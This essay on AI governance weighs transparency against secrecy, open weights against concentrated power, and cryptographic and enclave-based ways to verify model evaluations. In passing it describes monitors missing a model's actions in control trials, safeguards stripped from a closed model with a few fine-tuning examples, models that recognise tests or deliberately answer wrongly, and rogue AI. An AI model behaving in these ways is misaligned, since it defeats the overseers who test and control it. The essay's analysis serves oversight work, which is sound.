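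In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency can reduce trust by encouraging deception. People who know that the public will see everything they write "may massage the truth", and employers may write uninformative references. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials who know citizens can request their documents may switch from writing to talking. A developer's staff might similarly describe the monitors' failures as "anomalies", or discuss them only in meetings. A rule requiring the developer to publish page 55 could therefore stop staff from writing it at all.

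Nguyen thinks that making experts justify themselves in public can also damage their work. Experts often act on experience that they can't explain to laypeople, and if they are unwilling to lie, they may start to act only on reasons that laypeople understand. *On "Transparency is Surveillance"* gives the example of Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities mainly by how little of their donations they spent internally. This seemed sensible to donors, including Nguyen. But charities competed for better ratings by spending less on staff and infrastructure, and beyond a certain point this made them worse at their work.

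A public limit on missed actions could distort AI testing in the same way. If the developer has to stop when the monitors miss more than one action in 100, its staff have a reason to choose easy trials. An experienced tester who senses that something is wrong with the model, but can't say what, may keep quiet because the numbers look fine. A bad result should therefore oblige the developer to stop, but the panel should be free to refuse approval even after a good result, so that its members can act on judgements they can't fully explain.

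Nguyen considers transparency worth its drawbacks when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The stakes are high when a company judges the safety of its own most valuable model, and its financial interest is a good reason for suspicion. Nguyen also finds that experts lose more when they have to explain themselves to the public than to other experts. A tester can describe a half-formed worry to a vetted specialist without simplifying it. Nguyen's argument therefore supports having vetted overseers, but it is a weak argument against public debate about the rules of secrecy, because nobody in that debate has to defend a technical judgement to laypeople.

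### Reasons, objections and consent

The hospital manager could demand to know the reasons for the developer's decision, to contest it, or to have a say in the rules. Vetted overseers can do only some of this on her behalf.

Overseers can read the secret reasons, but the public still won't know them. Lazar's standard is that ordinary members of the community can tell whether those in power are acting legitimately, so the developer owes them a general explanation whatever the overseers know. The overseers can confirm that the developer actually acted on the reasons in this explanation. This is valuable because O'Neill is right that people sometimes invent reasons for the public.

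Overseers can do much more to help her contest the decision. Pettit thought that a tribunal or a cross-party committee often hears a complaint more fairly than the general public would, so a closed hearing is not necessarily a defect, and some courts already hear secret evidence. But she must be able to start a complaint herself and get an answer, if only in general terms. The panel must be able to make the developer pause its use of the model during the investigation, and the developer must not be able to dismiss the panel. If the panel can only give advice, she still depends on the developer's goodwill, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

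Vetted overseers can't consent to the rules on a citizen's behalf. They owe their positions to those rules, so their approval can't make the rules legitimate. Setting the rules also doesn't require secrecy, since a general rule about what developers may withhold is rarely dangerous to discuss. Elected legislators can debate it in public and answer for it at the next election.

Legislators can consent to secrecy only for the people they represent, but hospitals in many countries may use the flawed software. Mill believed that voters should answer for their votes to people who couldn't vote, including all women in his day. By the same reasoning, a developer and the legislators who let it keep secrets also owe an explanation to the manager of a foreign hospital, who especially needs one because she can't vote the legislators out.

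## Must many people hold the models themselves to keep power from concentrating?

Suppose the manager of the foreign hospital wins a right to an explanation, a hearing and a pause in the model's use. Those rights help the manager only as long as the developer obeys whoever enforces them. If the developer's model can break into most computer networks, including those of courts and police forces, and nobody else has a comparable model, it is unclear who could make the developer obey.

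The argument for spreading capability as well as information is that people may need capable models of their own to defend a network against the model, or to manage without the developer's goodwill. The most direct way to provide them is to let everyone download the weights.

### What open weights disperse

Elon Musk said in 2015 that he co-founded OpenAI because the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", as Bostrom quotes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). OpenAI gave a more national reason when it released open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2. It said that broad access to capable American models would help "expand democratic AI rails", according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

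Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for open weights on behalf of countries that can't train leading models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. Other governments can still download an open-weight model, run a smaller version on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to a foreign company.

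Gomes adds that restrictions may lead people to hide their AI use. Smugglers shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using AI tools their organisations had banned. People do evade restrictions, but these figures don't establish that restrictions fail to reduce total use. The survey was also limited to public AI tools, so it did not cover downloaded weights.

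Open weights spread the use of AI much more than they spread power. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it whatever its developer later decides, a guarantee that users of a closed service don't have. But a hospital with one server can run only a few copies, while a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can run a vast number and also train the next model.

The supply of open models is also concentrated. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that wants more American open models, reports that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. A country that relies on these models can keep the ones it has, but it depends on a few foreign companies for new ones. Supply may become less concentrated, since *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the number of organisations making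 open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones.

Open weights can even remove a check on power. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open models on classified networks with "no usage policy to negotiate". This protects the government from a company's whims, but it also means a company can't block something like mass surveillance by refusing to help.

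### More rivals and less time to be careful

Bostrom's 2017 paper was mainly about publishing source code and scientific ideas, but much of its analysis also applies to weights. It separates the control problem, which is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness makes the race between developers closer, which affects the two problems differently.

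A close race makes the control problem harder. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the mechanism. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs 100 times slower than the unsafe one.

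A close race makes it less likely that a single developer will monopolise the benefits. But once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours people and states that are already rich. If the last obstacle is an idea, openness helps small groups. Suppose one developer has 100 researchers and ten rivals have ten each. If everyone shares what they know, and each group's chance of making the final discovery is proportional to its size, the large developer has a 50 per cent chance. If each group must discover everything alone, size probably matters more. If chances are proportional to the square of size, for example, the large developer's chance rises to 91 per cent.

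Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would reliably keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and competition among many humans did little to protect other hominid species. He tentatively concluded that a closer race between AI developers was bad for long-term safety. He thought its political effects were probably also bad on balance, because a world of many independent powers may be unable to coordinate. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise a developer's plans and goals.

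Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governments in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has proposed an international halt to advanced AI development. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments could therefore monitor the training of a catastrophically dangerous model far more easily than its use. Barnett classifies the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

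Gomes replies that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's paid training service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a fair criticism of such services, but a company can withdraw a training service or monitor how customers use it, and it can do neither with weights that people have downloaded.

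The formula for leaks can help to compare the two dangers. Suppose each party that holds a very dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Suppose also that if one party tries to seize power, each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of being able and willing to stop it. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them:

| Parties with comparable models | At least one causes a catastrophe | Nobody can stop a party that tries to seize power |
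|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 6 | 6% | 3% |
| 11 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 101 | 64% | Almost 0% |

The first few rival holders provide most of the protection against a seizure of power, while the danger of misuse grows with every new holder. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a good reason to want several holders of the most dangerous models, but not thousands. This argument doesn't apply to models that add little to what people can already download.

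The rivals also have to be independent. If one government could order all of them to stand aside, and would do so in one case out of five, the chance that nobody resists would be at least 20 per cent, however many rivals there were. Five companies in California are therefore a weaker check than the table implies, because they are all subject to the same government.

### A network of secretive laboratories

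*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio 2023) proposed a design in which several parties hold the models. Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, accepted that some AI research was too dangerous to publish. But if only a few laboratories could work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controlled those laboratories might have far too much power.

Bengio proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in a group of democracies. They would be independent of their governments, though mostly publicly funded, and would develop AI to defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. The laboratories would share their defensive methods and advances in AI capabilities with one another but keep both secret from the rest of the world. Attackers who knew the defensive methods could plan around them. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the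 work, perhaps pool computing power, and set common rules, including a ban on using the technology for military or economic dominance.

The aim was to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of about the same strength. Bengio rejected commercial laboratories partly because they would hoard important discoveries, and a laboratory far ahead of the rest would be a single point of failure. He wanted governments to negotiate the funding jointly because they might be tempted to use the technology against other countries or their own opponents.

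This design keeps most of the protection that a few rivals provide, without giving dangerous models to everyone. But laboratories that share everything may share the same flaw, though Bengio wanted them to pursue different approaches. The network would also leave out China and many of the countries Gomes is concerned about, and it could not check private companies whose models were much stronger than its own. In 2023 Bengio expected rogue AI to be based mostly on published research, but in 2026 the strongest known models are ones that companies have not released. The network would now need enough computing power to keep up with those companies, or a legal right to use their models.

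Bengio has continued to warn about both dangers. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. It argues for managing the technology as a global public good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Bengio as lead author, says that a key challenge for policymakers is getting the benefits of open-weight models while managing their risks.

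### Publishing the research and keeping the weights

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposed far more openness about research. Its *AI 2040 Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which would delay superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) from about 2030 to 2040.

The group prefers a regime called total research transparency. Developers would publish nearly all their research as they did it, including code, algorithms and experiments. The weights, some of the training data and a few other items would stay in a database that no human, not even the developer's own researchers, could view directly. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres, run experiments on partly trained models, or have an AI search the internal records and write a report.

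To keep the weights from getting out, the plan would limit the data leaving these centres to about one megabyte per second. That limit is weak by itself, because the weights of the top open models, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte, would take less than 12 days to send at that speed. But users would have to bid for the capacity, and a thief who obtained 1 per cent of it would need more than three years. The plan would also publish a copy of everything that left, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something harmless.

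The group also describes two more secretive regimes. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors, who would publish redacted reports. The researchers could go home, and would probably take many ideas with them. Under algorithmic security, the fully sealed version, researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not send any information out. Even a report might contain hidden data. The group made rough guesses about how many algorithmic secrets would leak to covert projects under each regime:

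| Regime | What may leave the research centres | Secrets that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but weights only to guarded data centres | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, researchers, and weights to guarded data centres | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights, to guarded data centres | 14% |

The guarded data centres would run the models for the public to use, because the group considers direct use perhaps the most important form of transparency. The first figure is below 100 per cent because some progress consists of large datasets, which would mostly stay inside the centres.

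The group says that its members are not security experts and invites better estimates. If its guesses are about right, filtering protects only another 20 per cent of the secrets and considerably weakens public criticism. Most of the protection comes from confining the people, and few researchers would accept being confined for years.

The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. If only insiders could see the evidence, officials would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Under total transparency, academics, rival companies and courts could check both the developers and the regulators. A developer would gain less by rushing to find a new algorithm, since its competitors would have it immediately. More companies in more countries could catch up, and anyone who tried to train a secret loyalty into a model would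 leave a public record of it.

The group admits that developers might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra likes the idea but expects a more limited regime, because total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

### Who would hold power under the plan?

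Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that the plan would move power from companies to governments, which have committed most of history's worst abuses. Krier also argued that forced publication would discourage invention, and that a plan banning new advanced open-weight models should not be presented as close to open source.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the US government can already inspect data centres and block models, so publication would let everyone else see what it sees. It favours reducing the incentive to invent new algorithms, because nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories. It also argues that an auditor can learn more from code and training data than from weights, which are for now "an uninterpretable pile of numbers", and that weights are easier to misuse.

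Some readers disagreed about what auditors need. One would rather have the weights than the code and training data, because many current methods for studying a model's inner workings need only the weights. One of the plan's authors then conceded that most of the training data would stay hidden, which weakens the case for relying on code and data. But auditors don't have to choose if they can run these methods on the weights inside the data centre without taking a copy.

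*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more serious problem that governments would have physical access to nearly everything people did with AI. The plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common AI chip, run with a guarantee that no records are kept, and up to 100 billion run without one. At those limits, one millionth of the computing power would be fully private. The critique also finds no procedure in the plan for deciding what to ban, apart from bargaining between powerful states. Citizens could therefore read almost all the research and still have little say in what happens next.

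One of the plan's authors replied that the alternatives would make surveillance worse, and that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. This concession is important because a government that adopted the plan could drop two of the features that most increase its power over citizens.

A mistake about publishing the research would be harder to correct. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader objected that nobody could take the published research back. Another warned that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and that developers would still benefit from being first. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan's authors put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken at about 50 per cent. They gave a covert project only about a 10 per cent chance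 of reaching a very advanced level undetected before 2040. If the deal collapsed, many developers would have nearly the same algorithms and no agreement to slow down, which is the close race Bostrom feared.

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He would side with the plan's critics if AI were sure to remain a normal technology, but would be closer to the plan's position if superintelligence were coming by 2030. Buterin is unsure which is true. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make everyone more willing to slow down. People who fear concentrated power could use the same method to agree on when to stop publishing model weights.

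### What people can still do when weights are closed

Several developers can compete while each keeps its model weights closed, and this is probably the easiest kind of dispersal to preserve. Rivals can test one another's claims and sometimes make the same discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography. They are a weaker check on a government with authority over all of them, or on the industry as a whole, since they share an interest in light regulation.

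It is much harder to keep power dispersed among governments. A government can regulate a company without having its weights, but only if the company needs something from that country. About 90 per cent of the computing performance of large AI clusters is in two countries, so most governments have little leverage. A network like Bengio's could let more of them share in running the strongest models, though each new site would be another place to steal the weights from.

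Many people can still use a model through its developer's service. This helps them find faults and defend their own systems, but it gives them little power, because the developer can refuse a request or a government can make the developer cut off access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. A closed service can't give people the independence that Pettit thought freedom requires.

Outside researchers lose the least from not holding the models, because they can run experiments inside a developer's data centre without a copy of the weights. Total research transparency and Bostrom's partial openness would both allow this. But to act as a check on the developer, they need a legal right to this access. Otherwise the developer can end the experiments when it dislikes the results.

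Developers could give people back some independence by publishing older weights once equally capable models are available to download. People would then have a model that nobody could take away, usually at little added risk. Bostrom noted that a developer's openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it later. A law or binding contract should therefore set the conditions for release in advance.

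None of this disperses power over a model that only its developer's staff can use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports one of the AI Futures Project's more modest proposals, limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer the public. A law could give the developer of the hypothetical hacking model six months, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. By then the developer would have to either let outside defenders use the model under supervision or use it only for safety tests and repairs. If the model is too dangerous for screened outsiders to use even under supervision, the developer should not use it to build its successor.

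## What can be proved about an AI system without revealing it?

A law giving the developer six months to let outside defenders use its hacking model would depend on the developer's own records of when the model was ready and what it could do. Most people could not read those records, so they would have to trust the developer, or the few overseers it admitted, not to alter them. Cryptographic methods reduce the need for this trust by letting anyone check certain claims about a secret without learning the secret.

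### A fingerprint of the 60 pages

The simplest method uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of letters and digits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to make two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. If someone publishes the hash of a document today and the document later, anyone can confirm that the document has not changed.

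Suppose the developer finishes its 60-page report on 1 March and publishes 60 hashes, one for each page. In September it publishes page 55, which records three missed actions in 200 trials. A journalist uses a free program to compute the page's hash and compares it with the one from March. If the developer has changed "three" to "two" since March, the two hashes will differ. Because each page has its own hash, the developer can reveal page 55 and keep the attack code secret. Vetted overseers can use the hashes to confirm that they all received the same pages, and an evaluator could publish a hash of each passage that a company redacts.

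The developer has to guard against guessing. If it published all of page 55 in March except the number of misses, a reader could fill in every number from 0 to 200, hash the 201 versions and see which hash matched the published one. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the page before hashing it, and reveal the string only when it reveals the page.

The developer could also cheat by writing two versions of page 55, one with three misses and one with none, publishing both hashes, and later revealing whichever suited it. A list with exactly one hash for each page prevents this, as long as outsiders keep dated copies of the list.

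### Anthropic's list of hidden flaws

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. More than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of flaw reports and working attacks in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and promised to release each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which "could be empty".

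Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November. By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has told the maintainers, and names the software when the time allowed for repairs runs out. Readers can then download the details and check them against the hash (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

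In June the security company VulnCheck used the ledger to count ten flaws that Anthropic still had not revealed after its 90-day deadline. Another 168 would reach the deadline within a month. Anthropic's promise in April had allowed up to 45 more days, so Anthropic had not necessarily broken it. But VulnCheck could check whether Anthropic was keeping to its timetable without knowing what the flaws were.

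The ledger is weaker evidence about dates, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, and then the public never learns what it was. The hashes do not show that the flaws are real, so readers depend on the maintainers and on outside security firms, which confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

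### Answer keys that nobody can read

A test of dangerous knowledge is hard to publish because the answers would amount to a manual. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers. A developer hashes its model's answer to a question and compares the result with the published hash. If they don't match, the developer learns that the model is wrong but doesn't learn the correct answer.

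Experts write questions and send them to an organiser along with hashes of their own answers. The organiser passes the questions to other experts, who also return hashed answers, and keeps only the questions on which enough experts agree. Identical answers have identical hashes, so the organiser can check for agreement without seeing the answers.

Each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a different spelling would change the hash. The answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a slow hash function that takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute per guess. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take one core a week, but a thousand cores could do it in ten minutes. If a language model narrowed the list to 100 likely names, one core would need less than two hours.

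Bricman aims to make guessing the answers difficult but not impossible. That is probably enough to deter casual readers, but not a well-equipped group. Attackers can also learn from the published questions what experts consider important. The method cannot detect a model that could give the right answer but deliberately gives a wrong one, and it does not suit abilities that short answers cannot test, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer network.

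### Two warheads and ten pairs of buckets

People can check a commitment only after someone reveals the document, but some secrets, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, should always stay secret. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If the buckets in each pair match, the tenth pair probably matches too. Alice then empties one bag into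 each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags probably held the same number. Bob doesn't know how many marbles the buckets started with, so the total tells him almost nothing about how many were in the bags.

If Alice's bags differed by five marbles, she would have to make one pair of buckets differ by five the other way and hope that Bob didn't count that pair. Because she can't predict Bob's choices, she would have a one in ten chance of succeeding, or one in a million if they ran the whole procedure six times.

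*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser and colleagues, 2014) describes a way for inspectors to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads without learning how to build one. The inspectors fire neutrons through a reference warhead and through the item they are checking, and detectors count the neutrons that get through at each point (Glaser, 2015).

The raw neutron counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to reach a fixed total, say 5,000. If a real warhead would let 1,200 neutrons reach a detector, the host preloads it with 3,800. A genuine warhead then produces a blank picture, with about 5,000 on every detector. A host with a fake warhead could preload a set of detectors to suit the fake, but the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. The host would have a 50 per cent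 chance of passing one round and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five.

In simulations for their earlier paper, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then demonstrated the idea physically in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, showing that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Their detectors had no electronics, which leaves either side less to tamper with. The scheme still depends on a genuine reference warhead, because two identical fakes would also match.

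### Proving a model's test score

Nobody has a reference model known to be safe, so proofs about AI verify calculations. The developer commits to its model's weights by publishing their hash, and an auditor supplies a test. The developer runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the model with that hash gave the stated result.

To do this, the developer sets out the calculation as a huge table of numbers linked by simple equations. For example, to prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, it would prove that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is at least 0 and less than 5. The proof shows that all the equations hold without revealing the numbers. In many modern systems, the developer's program replaces Bob's random choices with ones derived from a hash of the developer's own commitments. The developer can't steer these choices in practice, and anyone can check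 the finished proof later.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZkAudit, a system that lets a developer prove how it trained a model and how the model performs. They tested it on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. It cost $108 to prove whether any of about 1,000 training images resembled a copyright holder's work, and $8,456 to prove how the recommender would have behaved with different training. The developer can't hide a training image by leaving it out of the committed data, because the proof of training would then fail. But ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against harmful training data.

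Language models are much larger. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's method cuts checking to 12 milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

Proofs became much faster in 2026. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that handles a model with 32 billion weights and is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because of better hardware. The system does not yet hide the weights, but *Sable* cites another, FlashProve, that does and is about as fast. At FlashProve's rate, one Nvidia H100 chip would take about a minute to prove a 1,024-token run of a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, compared with 52 minutes at zkLLM's rate on an older chip.

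A test with 10,000 questions of that length would therefore keep one H100 busy for about a week, which a leading developer could easily afford. *Beyond Training* (2026) judged in September that such proofs cost far too much for commercial use on the strongest models, and found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered them. That is reasonable for proving every answer a company gives its customers, but an audit needs proofs of only a few thousand. Proofs are less practical for long hacking tasks, because an agent may produce millions of tokens and the cost rises faster than the length of the text.

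Proofs about training are further from practical use. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to process 512 tokens with a model of 13 billion weights. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens of training text. Anyone who wanted such a proof for a large model would have to accept one that covered only random samples of the training.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

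Running the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, is usually faster. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the auditor each check this signature. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, the auditor sends its encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the result.

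In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The enclave signed each result together with hashes of the model and the test, so a customer could later check that the model answering them was the one the auditor had tested. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip, which was also about 110 times faster. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51 per cent on a test of general knowledge and the full version scored 59 per cent, so an audit of one is only a rough guide to the other.

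Some newer graphics chips can work as enclaves themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of confidential tests only on a small language model, and thought that testing leading models would require much greater efficiency. By November, Trask and colleagues had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a sealed Nvidia H100 chip. The secret questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that sealing the chip slows it by less than 5 per cent, and they found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle. But the model they tested is far from the strongest of late 2026, and it ran on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and the researchers have not yet tried a test on that scale.

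An enclave also reduces the need for trust without removing it. Its guarantees hold only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together to break them. In this test, Google owned both the model and the computers, and a Google service checked the enclave's signature. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI, the nonprofit that ran one of the tests, could not have all the code inspected. AVERI knew and accepted this. The test is good evidence that the technology works on a commercial model, but it would do little to reassure someone who distrusts Google.

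A developer could rely less on any one manufacturer by repeating the audit in several makes of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues point out that outsiders can then believe the result if they trust any one of the manufacturers, but that a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights.

### Proving that a dangerous secret exists

Companies can also use a zero-knowledge proof to support a warning. In March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) reported that future quantum computers could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Google published a proof that it had a method for doing this, but not the method itself.

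The improvement stayed secret for two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that a French researcher then matched it by combining ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the improvement, now thinks the team should have published openly. The proof drew attention to the problem and revealed to rivals that a solution existed. In more dangerous circumstances, it would also have revealed to criminals whom to threaten.

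A warning without proof leaves attackers unsure whether there is anything to find. A proof removes that doubt for attackers as well as defenders, so it is most useful when defenders would otherwise ignore the warning. Google's earlier papers made this secret unusually easy to work out, so other secrets might stay hidden longer.

### A valid proof of a poor test

A proof is only as reliable as the program behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how bugs in Google's code let the security company produce a valid proof of a false claim. Google has fixed the bugs, and they did not affect its scientific result.

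Even with perfect code, these methods prove only that someone ran a particular calculation or had a particular file, not that the test was the right one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who sees the auditor's data before committing to a model could certify it as over 99 per cent accurate on that data, even though it was less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. The remedy is for the developer to commit to a model first and for the auditor to test it on fresh data.

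A proof also cannot establish that a good result means the model is safe, since the model may have recognised the test. Nor does a proof about one test cover the tests a developer leaves out. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that privately entered 27 versions of a model in a public ranking and published only the best score. The developer could have given a valid proof of that score. A regulator could require developers to publish a commitment before each test and later account for every commitment. Outsiders would then notice if a developer never reported a test it had registered, but not if it had run one without registering it.

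For the 60-page report, the developer could use these methods as follows:

| Pages | What the developer could do | What anyone could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–20, test results | Run the tests in an enclave | That the model achieved the stated success rates | Whether the tests were hard enough |
| 21–35, flaws and attack code | Publish a hash for each flaw, and the details after repair | That the details match the earlier hash | Whether the developer found other flaws |
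| 36–43, reasoning traces | Publish a hash for each trace | That any trace published later is unaltered | Whether the trace gives the model's real reasons |
| 44–51, security | Run outsiders' attacks on the monitors in an enclave | How many attacks the monitors caught | Whether a thief would know better attacks |
| 55, the missed actions | Prove that the secret log of 200 trials contains three misses | That the number matches the log | Whether staff recorded every trial correctly |

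### What many people can check

These methods are most helpful to people who doubt that the developer's record is honest. Anyone with a computer can check a hash or a published proof, and one person who finds a mismatch can expose it. So a thousand checkers are better than ten, as in the search for a flaw, but these checkers learn nothing they could leak. The hospital manager doesn't need to understand the mathematics if somebody she trusts does.

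These methods do much less to address the argument that the decisive objection may come from a critic nobody thought to invite. A proof can only establish the result of a check that someone has already written as a program. For example, all three missed actions might have come just after the model received an error message. Someone reading the log might notice this, but nobody would write a program to check for it without first suspecting a connection.

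Commitments help once somebody has raised an objection. If a critic later asks about error messages, the developer can prove the answer from the same log, and everyone can check that the developer has not altered the log since committing to it.

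## How much outside scrutiny do the closed evaluations of 2026 preserve?

A developer can use a secret log to prove the answer to a question only after somebody has thought of the question, and the people most likely to think of it are those who have read the log. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work in their offices and read some of their internal records. These embedded evaluators are the closest yet to the hypothetical panel of ten, so their contracts and first reports are a good test of how much oversight by many people remains when access is restricted.

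### From pledges to pilots

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitors and procedures as on the model.

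In September, after details of the break-in emerged, the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

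Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it is doing this because evaluators let it be publicly accountable without publishing everything.

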